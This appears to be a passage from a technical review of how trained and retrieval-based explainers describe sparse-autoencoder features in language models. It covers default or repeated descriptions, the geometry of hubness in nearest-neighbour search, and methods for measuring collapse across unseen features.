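The adapter with a full matrix, $f(\mathbf{v}) = W\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{b}$, reached a loss of 0.64 on its training features but 1.743 on held-out ones. On held-out features it still did slightly better than the adapter with just scaling and a bias, but worse than the low-rank adapter, which has a small fraction of its parameters. Stopping early would not have made it match the low-rank adapter. After one pass through the data its loss was 1.691, against 1.661 for the low-rank adapter, which kept improving.

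The reason is that a full matrix has enough freedom to memorize individual features, while scaling treats every direction alike and can't. A full matrix can map any 4,096 linearly independent vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space to any outputs. SAE decoder directions spread over nearly the whole space, so the matrix can adjust its output for one training feature without much disturbing the others. Pepper and colleagues describe the result as a lookup table. An unseen direction overlaps slightly with many memorized ones, and the resulting mixture of outputs need not mean anything.

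On the Wikipedia vectors, the full matrix worked best because more than 90 percent of their variance lies in about 200 dimensions, so fewer than a million of the matrix's parameters can have any effect. Each Wikipedia topic also had about 17 descriptions, while each SAE feature had only one, but Pepper and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation. The full matrix still didn't overfit badly with one description per topic, and it still overfit badly with six per SAE feature.

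Memorization could also lead to repeated descriptions, if the explainer gave an unseen feature the description of whichever training features it overlapped with. Pepper and colleagues don't report whether this happened. The remedies for memorization, such as a smaller adapter or more training features, would differ from those for a default answer.

Meng et al. and Li et al. fine-tune the language model itself, which means training far more parameters than any of these adapters has. Their explainers have no separate bias to inspect, so any default is spread through the weights. Pepper et al. compared the two methods directly on Goodfire features. A fine-tuned explainer had a hit rate of 62.3 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for the adapter with scaling and a bias. The two methods perform similarly, but the zero-vector results come only from adapters.

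### Accuracy on unseen features

The best explainers describe unseen features correctly too often for default answers to dominate their output. In Li and colleagues' study, a judge model scored the trained explainer 76.2 out of 100. The same model without training scored only 40.1, even though the researchers tried five injection scales for it and counted the best result. Training raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 24.1 to 43.5, and a trained version that started from the instruction-tuned model reached 57.1.

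These scores include partial credit. The judge's instructions assign 75 points to a prediction that is "related and fairly similar" to the reference, such as one about jazz musicians and concerts when the reference is about music. An average of 76.2 could therefore come from many exact matches and some failures, or from descriptions that are nearly all roughly right.

Meng and colleagues instead measure agreement as the share of features for which a judge model rates the description as matching the reference. They use three test sets for each SAE. The first has 1,000 features that meet the same quality standard as the training pairs. The other two have features with top marks for coherence and specificity. One contains 200 with low index numbers, and the other 1,000 from the whole dictionary. The best explainer, trained on layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, matched the reference for 52.3 percent of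 the first set, 80.5 percent of the low-index set and 56.1 percent of the whole-dictionary set. Without training, the same model matched it for between 1.2 and 2.5 percent.

The explainer also reached 56.5 to 65.9 percent agreement on a different SAE for the same layer, though it had seen none of that SAE's features. An explainer that relied on a few stock phrases would be unlikely to do so well on both SAEs.

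However, all the test features had passed Meng and colleagues' quality filter, which removes incoherent features, the ones whose vectors are most likely to be hard to interpret. The agreement figures therefore exclude the features most likely to get a default description. Even among the features that passed, the best explainer failed on nearly half of two test sets, and Meng and colleagues don't count how many of the failures share a description.

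Agreement is much lower for small models and late layers. With 12,000 training pairs, agreement on features of ordinary quality falls from 48.1 percent at layer 16 of the 27B model to 24.5 percent at layer 53. For the 1B model, it falls from 19.6 percent at layer 7 to 3.9 percent at layer 22. Meng and colleagues suggest that late injection leaves the model with too few layers to process the vector, though the SAEs also differ from layer to layer. The low agreement makes the 1B explainer at layer 22 a good place to look for collapse in trained explainers.

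SAE features only ever add their direction to an activation, so the opposite direction has no agreed meaning and is unfamiliar input for an explainer. When Meng and colleagues injected the reverse of a feature described as "lessons learned", the explainer produced "lesson plan". The reverse of "recent events" gave "dates and years". In these selected examples, the explainer fell back on something near the original meaning rather than on one phrase for all strange vectors. But the reverse of a second feature about lessons also gave "lesson plan", although the two decoder directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. The explainer may therefore have one stock phrase for each region of meaning.

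### Weak and strong injection

Varying the injection strength is the most direct way to make a vector hard to read. Meng and colleagues trained and tested separate explainers at several values of $\alpha$ and measured their agreement with the references:

| Test set | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.10$ | $\alpha = 0.20$ (default) | $\alpha = 1.00$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-standard features | 18.9% | 50.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
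| Low-index, top marks | 44.5% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Whole dictionary, top marks | 16.2% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 53.4% |

Agreement barely changes for injection strengths between 0.10 and 1.00. At 0.01, where the injected vector is a hundredth as long as the surrounding activations, agreement drops by about two thirds on the two larger sets and by nearly half on the low-index set.

Meng and colleagues print none of the descriptions written at a strength of 0.01, so we can't tell whether they were generic or merely wrong. The judge was told to count a description as agreeing if it is broader than the reference but includes it, so a vague but true description would often pass. The many failures at 0.01 were therefore probably descriptions that didn't fit the feature at all. The explainer could still have fallen back on a default description, because a default such as "references to specific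 locations" would be wrong for most features and would fail too. Counting the distinct descriptions at each strength would show whether it did.

Pepper and colleagues weakened the vector only at test time, so their adapter received weaker signals than those it had learned from. Meng and colleagues gave their explainer a full training run at each strength, so it could learn to read the weaker signals. Its remaining accuracy at 0.01 shows that fine-tuning can partly compensate for a weak vector, but is little evidence of how an explainer trained at 0.2 would handle one.

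Untrained explainers produce generic text when the scale is too high, whereas the trained adapters do so at low scales. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, inserted decoder directions into Gemma 2B and asked for the meaning of the word at that position. The model gave contradictory explanations when the scale was too low and empty ones when it was too high, for instance that the feature meant "a word, phrase, or sequence of words" for something specific. An untrained model has no learned bias to fall back on, so its default comes from the prompt, which asks for the definition of a word. This default appears when the vector is too large for the model to interpret. The adapter trained on capitals reverted to similar dictionary language at its highest scale.

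Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to detect such failures by measuring the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer as entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Entropy tended to rise at high scales, where the text became generic. In the invented example about software, the nine descriptions have an entropy of 3.12 bits, close to the maximum of 3.17, so the model would be almost completely uncertain even if it answered with a fluent "technical terms". But entropy was often lowest at small scales, and sometimes at a scale of zero, where the model receives no information about the feature. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the model has used the vector, since it can also be confident in its default description.

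### Default answers in activation oracles

Researchers have measured vague answers more directly in activation oracles, the question-answering explainers described earlier. These read activations from particular texts instead of SAE features, so the results apply only by analogy. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test in which an oracle answered questions about 33 problem-solving transcripts in mathematics, physics and logic. A judge model classed 49.4 percent of the answers as vague or generic.

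They also gave the target model arithmetic problems and had the oracle predict the answer from the activations before the model had written anything. The oracle defaulted to "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They didn't check whether the correct number was among the oracle's next most likely answers. If it was, the oracle had extracted some information from the activation but the default outranked it, much as "technical terms" outranks the eight specific descriptions. Asking for more detail is not a simple fix, since *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, reports that the oracles then confidently make things up.

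*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that many questions in the original training set can't easily be answered from the activations supplied with them, so training may reward the oracle for guessing. An explainer trained on SAE features could learn to guess in the same way. If a reference description is wrong, or depends on details that the decoder direction doesn't reveal, the explainer can lower its loss only by learning which descriptions are common.

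An explainer can give a correct answer without using the vector. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) points out that an explainer is a language model and can answer some questions from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its output would change after an intervention on its activations. Its predictions were exactly right 64.0 percent of the time. A version trained without the activation was still right 59.9 percent of the time, because the prompt also contained the text being processed. A feature-description prompt contains no such text, so an explainer trained on descriptions without the vectors could produce only its default description. Its score would show how much of an explainer's measured accuracy the default can account for. Neither Li and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues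 report that score.

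## How hubs form when descriptions are retrieved by similarity

A retriever picks the entry in its description bank that is most similar to a feature's vector. Unlike a text generator, it doesn't learn which phrases are common, so it has no default answer. It can still give one description to many features, because in a space with many dimensions a few items, called hubs, tend to be among the nearest neighbors of a large share of the others.

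### Counting hubs

The k-occurrence count, $N_k(i)$, is the number of queries that have item $i$ among their $k$ nearest neighbors. Here the queries are the vectors of unseen features and the items are the descriptions in the bank. If the system gives each feature one description, $k = 1$ and $N_1(i)$ is the number of features that receive description $i$.

With $Q$ queries, the counts always add up to $kQ$, so when a hub appears more often, other items must appear less often. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a paper on a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, calls items that never appear as neighbors "antihubs". In a description bank, an antihub is a description that no feature receives, even if it would be right for some features.

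The usual summary of hubness is the skewness of the counts,

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i}\big(N_k(i) - \mu\big)^3}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Skewness is zero when the counts are symmetric around their mean, and large when most items have low counts and a few have very high ones.

The skewness of $N_1$, the number of features that receive each description, describes the shape of the distribution but doesn't show how many features the hubs receive. Suppose ten descriptions are assigned to 1,000 features. If one description goes to 910 features and the other nine go to 10 each, the skewness is 2.67. It is also 2.67 if one goes to 190 and the other nine go to 90 each. Skewness also depends on $\mu$, the average number of features per description. If every feature received a description at random, the skewness would be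 about $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, which is 1 when $\mu$ is 1 and 10 when $\mu$ is 0.01.

### Why central points become hubs

The standard explanation comes from Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*. They generated 10,000 random points with independent coordinates, found each point's five nearest neighbors by Euclidean distance, and repeated this in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions. The last column gives the correlation between $N_5$ and a point's distance from the center of the data.

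| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data | Correlation, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 | −0.053 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 | −0.877 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 | −0.874 |

Strong hubs form in 100 dimensions, and they are the points closest to the center. In three dimensions, no hubs form and a point's position makes almost no difference.

Central points have an advantage in any number of dimensions. If the queries $\mathbf{x}$ average to zero, the mean squared distance from a point $\mathbf{y}$ to a query is

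$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{y}\|^2,$$

so a point with a smaller $\|\mathbf{y}\|$ is closer to the queries on average. In three dimensions this hardly matters, because with 10,000 points nearly every query has some neighbors right beside it. In 100 dimensions nothing is right beside anything else. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, nearly all points are about 10 units from the center and about 14 from each other.

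A point two standard deviations closer to the center than is typical is about 8.6 units from it, and its average distance to the other points is about 13.1 instead of 14.1. That difference is small in relative terms, but the distances from any one point to the others have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. A rough calculation suggests that this point would be among the five nearest neighbors of 30 to 40 others, compared with only about one for a point at the typical distance from the center. Radovanović and colleagues prove that for normal data the gap in average distance keeps growing with the number of dimensions, once that number is large enough.

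Geometry also rules out large hubs in low dimensions. When the same points serve as queries and items, a point can be the single nearest neighbor of at most 2 others on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three dimensions. This limit grows exponentially with dimension. High-dimensional spaces therefore allow large hubs, but whether they form depends on how the data are distributed.

### Intrinsic dimension and clusters

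Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data vary. It can be smaller than the number of coordinates because real coordinates often depend on one another. For example, points on a flat sheet in a 100-dimensional space have 100 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of two. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness correlated more strongly with estimated intrinsic dimension (0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62).

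Another test of this used a data set of 2,000 handwritten digits with 216 measurements each. Its intrinsic dimension is only about 8.5, and the skewness of $N_{10}$ is 0.83. Shuffling the values of each measurement among the digits preserves every measurement's distribution but removes the dependencies between measurements. After shuffling, skewness rose to 5.49, although the number of measurements hadn't changed.

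Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to be near the center of a cluster rather than the center of the whole data set. For the handwritten digits, $N_{10}$ has a correlation of −0.11 with distance from the overall center and −0.69 with distance from the nearest cluster center. Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest, which exaggerates the difference somewhat, but they found the same pattern in most of the data sets.

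For features, this suggests several local hubs, perhaps one among features for code and another among features for verb forms. Each hub's description would be repeated across its own group of features. Checking only for one description that dominates the whole dictionary could miss these hubs.

### How regression pulls predictions toward the center

Retrieving text for a vector often requires a map between two spaces, such as one from image features to word vectors. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) showed in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* that a common way of learning this map creates additional hubs.

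Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the vector of a training example and $\mathbf{y}_i$ the vector of its label. Ridge regression finds the matrix $M$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \|M\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{y}_i\|^2 + \lambda\|M\|^2.$$

The first term penalizes prediction errors, and the second penalizes large entries in $M$. For a new example $\mathbf{x}$, the system computes $M\mathbf{x}$ and returns the label closest to it.

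These predictions tend to be closer to the center than the labels are. A label usually has some part that the example doesn't reveal, and the best guess for that part is its average, which is zero in centered data. The penalty shrinks the predictions further. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the training examples and labels, the predictions are

$$MX = Y\,\big[X^{\top}(XX^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}X\big].$$

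The matrix in brackets can't lengthen any vector, because its largest singular value is $\sigma_X^2/(\sigma_X^2 + \lambda)$, which is at most 1, where $\sigma_X$ is the largest singular value of $X$. The predictions therefore can't spread further along their widest direction than the labels do along theirs. This is also true of ordinary least squares, where $\lambda$ is zero.

To see how shrinkage leads to hubs, expand the squared distance between a prediction and a label:

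$$\|M\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}\|^2 = \|M\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{y}\|^2 - 2\,(M\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{y}.$$

The term $\|M\mathbf{x}\|^2$ is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The term $\|\mathbf{y}\|^2$ gives labels with short vectors the same advantage for every query. Only the last term measures how well a particular label matches a particular prediction.

Suppose that the labels have standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates, the predictions have standard deviation $t$, and both are normal and independent. From one label to another, $\|\mathbf{y}\|^2$ varies by about $s^2\sqrt{2d}$ and the matching term by about $2ts\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of the two is

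$$\frac{s^2\sqrt{2d}}{2ts\sqrt{d}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,t}.$$

With equal spreads, the ratio is 0.71. If the predictions shrink to $t = 0.4s$, it rises to 1.77, so a label's length affects its rank more than its match with the query does. The same short labels then rank first for many queries.

Shigeto and colleagues propose training the regression in reverse, to predict examples from labels, then mapping all the labels into the example space and searching there. This shrinks the labels instead of the examples. When the labels have 0.4 times the spread of the examples, the ratio falls to 0.28, and the match matters most.

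### Assumptions of the proof

Shigeto and colleagues reach this conclusion by a slightly different route. They prove that if the squared lengths of two labels differ by $\gamma$ standard deviations, the shorter label is closer to the queries by an average of

$$\Delta = \sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\sqrt{d}\,s^2$$

in squared distance. For a fixed set of queries, labels with less spread therefore produce weaker hubs. They then rescale the reversed arrangement until its queries have the same spread as in the original one. With a shrinkage factor of 0.4, the queries have a spread of 0.4 in both cases, while the labels have a spread of 1 in the original arrangement and 0.16 in the reversed one.

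This comparison rests on three assumptions:

- The example space and the label space have the same number of dimensions.
- Examples and labels are independent and normally distributed, with equal spread in every direction.
- The mapped vectors are also normal with equal spread in every direction, and differ only in having less of it.

The independence assumption is the oddest, because there would be nothing to learn if an example and its correct label were unrelated. It matters less than it seems to, because almost all the labels competing for a query are wrong. The shrinkage result also strictly applies only to the training examples and the direction in which they are most spread out. Shigeto and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet these assumptions and rely on experiments to support the method.

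The paper also gives an argument that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Suppose that labels become sparser with distance from the center, and that a query is a fixed distance from its correct label. A query on the inner side of that label then has more competing labels nearby than one on the outer side. Ordinary regression moves queries inward, which puts more competing labels near them.

### An example in one dimension

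Suppose five examples have the correct labels −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and regression predicts 0.4 times the correct label for each. The predictions are then −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The nearest label is −1 for the first, 0 for the middle three and 1 for the last.

| Label | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_1$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The mean count is 1, the variance is 1.2 and the average cubed deviation is also 1.2, so the skewness is $1.2/1.2^{1.5} \approx 0.91$. The central label is now a hub, the outer labels are antihubs, and only one of the five answers is correct.

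Reversing the map leaves the examples at −2 to 2 and moves the labels to −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The labels are now retrieved 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2 times, respectively. The central hub is gone, the skewness is zero, and three answers are correct, but the two outermost labels make up four of the five answers.

The one-dimensional case shows the pull toward the center but understates the benefit of reversing the map. A line has only two ends, so examples far from the center collect at one or the other. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly every label lies farthest out in some direction, so the examples can spread over many labels.

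### Results on translation and image labeling

Shigeto and colleagues tested both directions, mapping examples to labels ("forward" in the table) and labels to examples ("reversed"), on three tasks. For translation, the system received the vector of a foreign word and had to find its English equivalent, using 500-dimensional word vectors learned from Wikipedia. For image labeling, it learned from photographs of 40 kinds of animal and then had to name 10 other kinds. The third task was synthetic and used 300-dimensional random vectors, with 8,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing.

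| Task | Correct, forward | Correct, reversed | $N_1$ skewness, forward | $N_1$ skewness, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.7% | 31.5% | 50.29 | 11.91 |
| German | 0.4% | 21.6% | 43.00 | 12.49 |
| French | 0.3% | 36.6% | 67.79 | 2.56 |
| Russian | 0.2% | 21.9% | 95.05 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 0.2% | 31.9% | 62.12 | 5.15 |
| Hindi | 2.9% | 31.1% | 23.75 | 10.45 |
| Image labeling | 22.6% | 41.3% | 2.61 | 0.08 |
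| Synthetic | 13.8% | 87.6% | 24.19 | 0.46 |

Reversing the map reduced skewness and raised accuracy in every case. The effect was largest in translation, where the forward map almost never found the right word. The reversed map left no sign of hubs in the synthetic data, which come closest to the assumptions of the proof.

With ten animal labels, the highest possible skewness is 2.67, so a value of 2.61 means that one label stood out from nine roughly equal ones. The skewness doesn't show how many images received that label.

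Accuracy depends on more than hubs. Shigeto and colleagues tested canonical correlation analysis, which maps examples and labels into a shared space. On the images it had a lower skewness than the forward map (2.00) but was right only 9.2 percent of the time. The results in the table also come from searches by Euclidean distance, where the length of a label's vector directly affects its rank. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so a retriever that uses it could gain much less from reversing the map.

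### What the theory predicts for features

The image-classifier system from the first section resembles Shigeto and colleagues' setup, since it uses a learned linear map to translate features into CLIP's space. It ranks descriptions by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so shorter predictions alone would not change the ranking. But the average of CLIP's text vectors may be far from zero. Shrinkage would then pull every prediction toward that average, and descriptions pointing in its direction would rank high for many features. These might well include broad phrases such as "technical terms", which have something in common with many specific descriptions, but this is speculation.

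Li and colleagues' retriever compares decoder directions directly by inner product, with no learned map. Its descriptions scored lower than the trained explainer's, both with the judge model and when the simulator predicted activations from them (33.7 against 45.1). Hubs could account for part of the gap, but so could the fact that the nearest feature often means something else. Li and colleagues report no hub counts, so hubness in this retriever is only a prediction.

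Unequal vector lengths are one possible source of hubs. The inner product is

$$\langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v} \rangle = \|\mathbf{v}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. A training vector of length 2 with a cosine of 0.3 therefore beats a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. Long vectors would be hubs here, whereas short vectors are hubs in a search by Euclidean distance.

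This problem disappears if all decoder directions have the same length, as many SAE training methods ensure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that SAEs trained with a penalty on activation size need such a constraint, because otherwise training can lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions. The constraint is optional for Top-K SAEs, which keep only the $K$ strongest features for each token. *Llama Scope* (2024), which introduced the SAEs that Li and colleagues used for Llama, describes Top-K training as resetting every decoder direction to length one after each batch. If the released vectors also have length one, the inner product ranks them exactly as cosine similarity does. Li and colleagues don't give the lengths, but anyone can measure them in the released files.

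One of their results is weak evidence against large differences in vector length between layers. If one layer had much longer vectors than the rest, a search over all layers would mostly return features from that layer, and restricting the search to the new feature's own layer should help a lot. But the search over all layers did better for Llama, and restricting it raised Gemma's score only from 32.4 to 33.1, within the margin of error.

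### Hubs among vectors of equal length

Vectors of equal length can still form hubs. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) proves that vectors spread uniformly over a sphere have no hubs, because no position on the sphere is more central than any other. Normally distributed data searched by cosine similarity lack hubs for the same reason. But decoder directions are unlikely to be uniform, since SAEs learn groups of related features with similar directions. Pepper and colleagues found that decoder directions also spread over nearly the whole activation space, so their intrinsic dimension is high.

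Decoder directions may also have a nonzero mean. The average inner product between a training vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ and all the queries equals $\langle \mathbf{v}_i, \bar{\mathbf{v}} \rangle$, where $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is the mean of the query vectors. If $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is far from zero, the training vectors closest to it in direction are the most likely to be hubs. Computing these averages for a whole dictionary takes a single matrix multiplication.

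The closest measurements come from another set of vectors inside language models. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) searched for neighbors among the vectors that five models use to score possible next tokens. Each model has one such vector for each token in its vocabulary. They counted a token as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbors of at least 100 others. They ran the search on the original vectors and again after scaling them all to the same length.

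| Model | Hubs, original | Hubs, equal length | Skewness, original | Skewness, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 182 | 2 | 48.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 42 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 219 | 213 | 28.1 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 154 | 157 | 120.0 | 51.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 121 | 131 | 133.8 | 187.7 |

Scaling the vectors to equal length almost eliminated hubs in OLMo but not in the other models. In Llama, the largest hub was among the neighbors of 75,630 tokens before scaling and 9,633 afterward. Equal length alone is therefore not enough to prevent hubs, although decoder directions are different vectors and may be more evenly spread.

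The hubs were mostly junk with no meaningful connection to their neighbors, such as strings of unusual whitespace or OPT's filler token "madeupword0000". If a feature retriever had similar hubs, it might copy a precise description of one odd feature to hundreds of unrelated ones. The output would be repetitive and wrong but not vague, so a search for generic wording would miss it.

### Hubs and repeated entries in the bank

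Some repetition in Li and colleagues' retriever would come from the bank itself. It retrieves a training feature, and several training features can have the same description $D$. The count for a description is the sum over all of them:

$$N_1(D) = \sum_{i:\,D_i = D} N_1(i).$$

In McCann's collection of human descriptions, 101 of the 722 features are described as "plural nouns". If a retriever chose all 722 equally often, no vector would be a hub, but 14 percent of new features would still be called "plural nouns". To tell whether a description is repeated because of hubs or because many features share it, we need to count how often each vector and each description is retrieved.

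Li and colleagues' test set is also too small to identify hubs from the skewness of retrieval counts. They tested 1,550 features, while their figures imply about 128,000 training features in each of 31 layers, or roughly four million in all. The average training feature would be retrieved about 0.0004 times, and random choice alone would give a skewness of about 50, so a high skewness would be weak evidence of hubs. A better test would search with a much larger set of features, or check whether any training vector was the nearest neighbor of dozens of the 1,550.

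### Repeated labels for image neurons

Research on labeling neurons in image classifiers offers some indirect evidence. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a method for labeling each neuron in a network with a concept from a list of candidates. The method records how strongly the neuron responds to each image in a set, uses CLIP to measure how well each concept fits each image, and chooses the concept whose pattern of fit across the images is most similar to the neuron's pattern of responses.

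*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports a test of this method on 64 neurons, with the 20,000 most common English words as candidates. The neurons received only 22 different words, whereas words chosen at random would probably not have repeated. But some of the repeats may be correct, since neurons in one network can respond to the same things, and a count of distinct words doesn't distinguish these from repeats caused by hubs.

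*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares CLIP-Dissect with an older method, Network Dissection, on a different classifier. CLIP-Dissect tended to assign more abstract labels, including "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are strange for image neurons and are the kind of label a hub might produce. But its labels were also more varied overall, and hubs should make labels less varied. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Network Dissection can use only concepts that people have marked in its images, which limits its variety.

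### Frequent words in text generation

Language models also repeat certain outputs when they generate text. $N_k$ can describe this repetition, although the cause is different. Nielsen and colleagues gave the five models 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and recorded the ten most probable next tokens for each passage. For every model and collection, skewness was above 40 and at least one token was in the top ten for more than 10,000 passages.

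These hubs were ordinary frequent tokens, such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks. The more often a token occurred in a text collection, the more often the models ranked it among the most likely continuations, with correlations of at least 0.63. The hubs also varied with the kind of text. For Pythia's predictions on one collection, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies from that collection but only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books. By contrast, the junk hubs in the vocabulary search had no clear relationship with frequency.

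Nielsen and colleagues also prove that these prediction hubs don't come from the geometric effect that makes central points hubs. That effect requires nearly equal distances, which here would mean nearly equal probabilities for all tokens, and trained models don't produce those. They found that when Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other tokens.

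A text generator's default description resembles a prediction hub because both are likely guesses in many cases. Favoring likely guesses is harmless when predicting the next word, but an explainer has to distinguish features from one another, so a description that is often roughly right can still be unhelpful.

Frequent tokens, however, are not evidence of repeated descriptions. "The Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" uses "the" twice and still identifies one person. $N_1$ must therefore count whole descriptions to measure repetition in a text generator. The remedy also depends on the cause. Normalization and reversed retrieval change how a system compares vectors with candidate descriptions, so they don't apply to a text generator, which makes no such comparison.

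## Detecting collapse across a set of unseen features

To find out whether an explainer collapses, a tester has to collect its descriptions of many unseen features and count how often they repeat. The same words may correctly describe several related features, so the tester also needs a second set of descriptions of the same features, usually the reference descriptions, to show how much repetition to expect.

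### Collecting the descriptions

The sample should be random and unfiltered. A quality filter like the one Meng and colleagues use excludes the hard-to-read vectors that are most likely to get a default answer.

In the SAE that Meng and colleagues inspected by hand, a random sample of 1,000 features would contain roughly 775 with no coherent pattern. An explainer that called 400 of those "various technical contexts" might be right. The tester should therefore rate each feature's coherence from its activating texts and report the coherent features separately.

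Developers also need to set enough features aside for testing before training. For one Llama SAE, He and colleagues trained on 30,000 of the 32,768 features, which left 2,768 for tests. For each Gemma-2-9B SAE, they trained on 15,000 of 16,384, which left only 1,384.

Every feature should get the same prompt, the same injection strength and greedy decoding. Sampling tokens at random would vary the wording and hide repetition, and so does picking the best of several candidates. Pepper and colleagues generate six descriptions per feature and keep the one that scores highest, so a default description is kept only if no other candidate scores higher. That is a reasonable way to use an explainer when scores are available, but a test for collapse should count the descriptions a user would get without them.

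### Counting exact and near duplicates

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable rule for exact duplicates. After converting each output to lower case and standardizing the spaces, the researchers flag every output that matches the output for a different input, including the first in each matching group.

Detecting near duplicates requires a measure of similarity. An embedding model can turn each description into a vector, and two descriptions count as near duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the tester can have a language model paraphrase some of the descriptions, and look for a similarity value that most pairs of a description and its paraphrase exceed and almost no unrelated pairs do.

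"Almost no" has to mean a very low rate. A sample of 1,000 descriptions contains 499,500 pairs, so a false-match rate of 0.2 percent produces about 1,000 false matches. If these fall at random and the tester merges every chain of matches into one group, about 80 percent of the features will end up in a single false group. It is safer to count matching pairs, or to require every member of a group to match every other member.

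The same threshold must apply to the reference descriptions, because an explainer might use one phrase for both "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs." That would raise the count of exact duplicates without losing any meaning.

### A worked case with 1,000 features

Suppose that an explainer gives 400 of 1,000 unseen features the same description and each of the other 600 a unique one. By McCann's formula, the resolution of these descriptions is

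$$\log_2 1000 - \frac{400}{1000}\log_2 400 = 9.97 - 3.46 = 6.51 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose also that 100 of the same features share one reference description and the other 900 have unique ones. The resolution of the references is

$$\log_2 1000 - \frac{100}{1000}\log_2 100 = 9.97 - 0.66 = 9.30 \text{ bits}.$$

The explainer's descriptions lose 3.46 bits and the references lose 0.66 bits on the same features, so only the difference, 2.79 bits, is attributable to the explainer.

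| | Explainer | References |
|---|---|---|
| Features with the most common description | 400 | 100 |
| Distinct descriptions | 601 | 901 |
| Resolution (maximum 9.97 bits) | 6.51 | 9.30 |
| Chance that two random features share a description | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Skewness of description counts | 24.5 | 30.0 |

Skewness ranks the two sets in the wrong order. When one description is common and all the others are unique, skewness equals $(m-2)/\sqrt{m-1}$, where $m$ is the number of distinct descriptions. The references have more distinct descriptions, so their skewness is higher even though they contain much less repetition. A retriever with a fixed description bank avoids this problem because unused entries count as zeros, which keeps $m$ constant. But even with a bank of 2,000 entries, the two values would be close, at 44.5 and 41.5. Skewness is therefore worth reporting only together with the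 sizes of the largest groups.

The tester should then look at which features share the explainer's common description. If the 400 include all 100 features that share a reference description, the explainer may have wrongly given the same description to the other 300. To check whether the description fits them, the tester can record which texts in a shared corpus activate each feature. McCann proposes measuring the overlap between two features' activating texts as a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. If a group of features has the same description but rarely responds to the same texts, that is good evidence of collapse.

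This comparison uses the references as the standard, but they may be too repetitive themselves. If a weak model wrote them, the comparison will understate the explainer's excess repetition. A second set of references from a stronger model is a useful check.

### How sample size affects the figures

Resolution can't exceed $\log_2 N$, so it rises with the number of features even if the explainer stays the same. When 40 percent of features share a description and the rest are unique, the resolution is 4.52 bits for 100 features, 6.51 for 1,000 and 8.50 for 10,000. Dividing by the maximum makes the values less dependent on the number of features in this case, giving 68, 65 and 64 percent.

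Sampling doesn't help when the repetition is spread over many small groups. Suppose that a dictionary has 100,000 features and that exactly five features share each description. Each feature in a sample of 1,000 has four partners, and each partner has about a 1 percent chance of being in the sample. Only about 4 percent of the sampled features will therefore share a description with another feature in the sample. The resolution will be over 99 percent of its maximum for the sample, compared with 86 percent for the full dictionary.

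The chance that two random features share a description doesn't have this problem. If group $a$ has $n_a$ members, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

On average, this estimate is the same at any sample size. For the dictionary with groups of five, it is 1 in 25,000 pairs, or about 20 matching pairs in a sample of 1,000 features. A small sample makes the estimate noisy but doesn't push it down.

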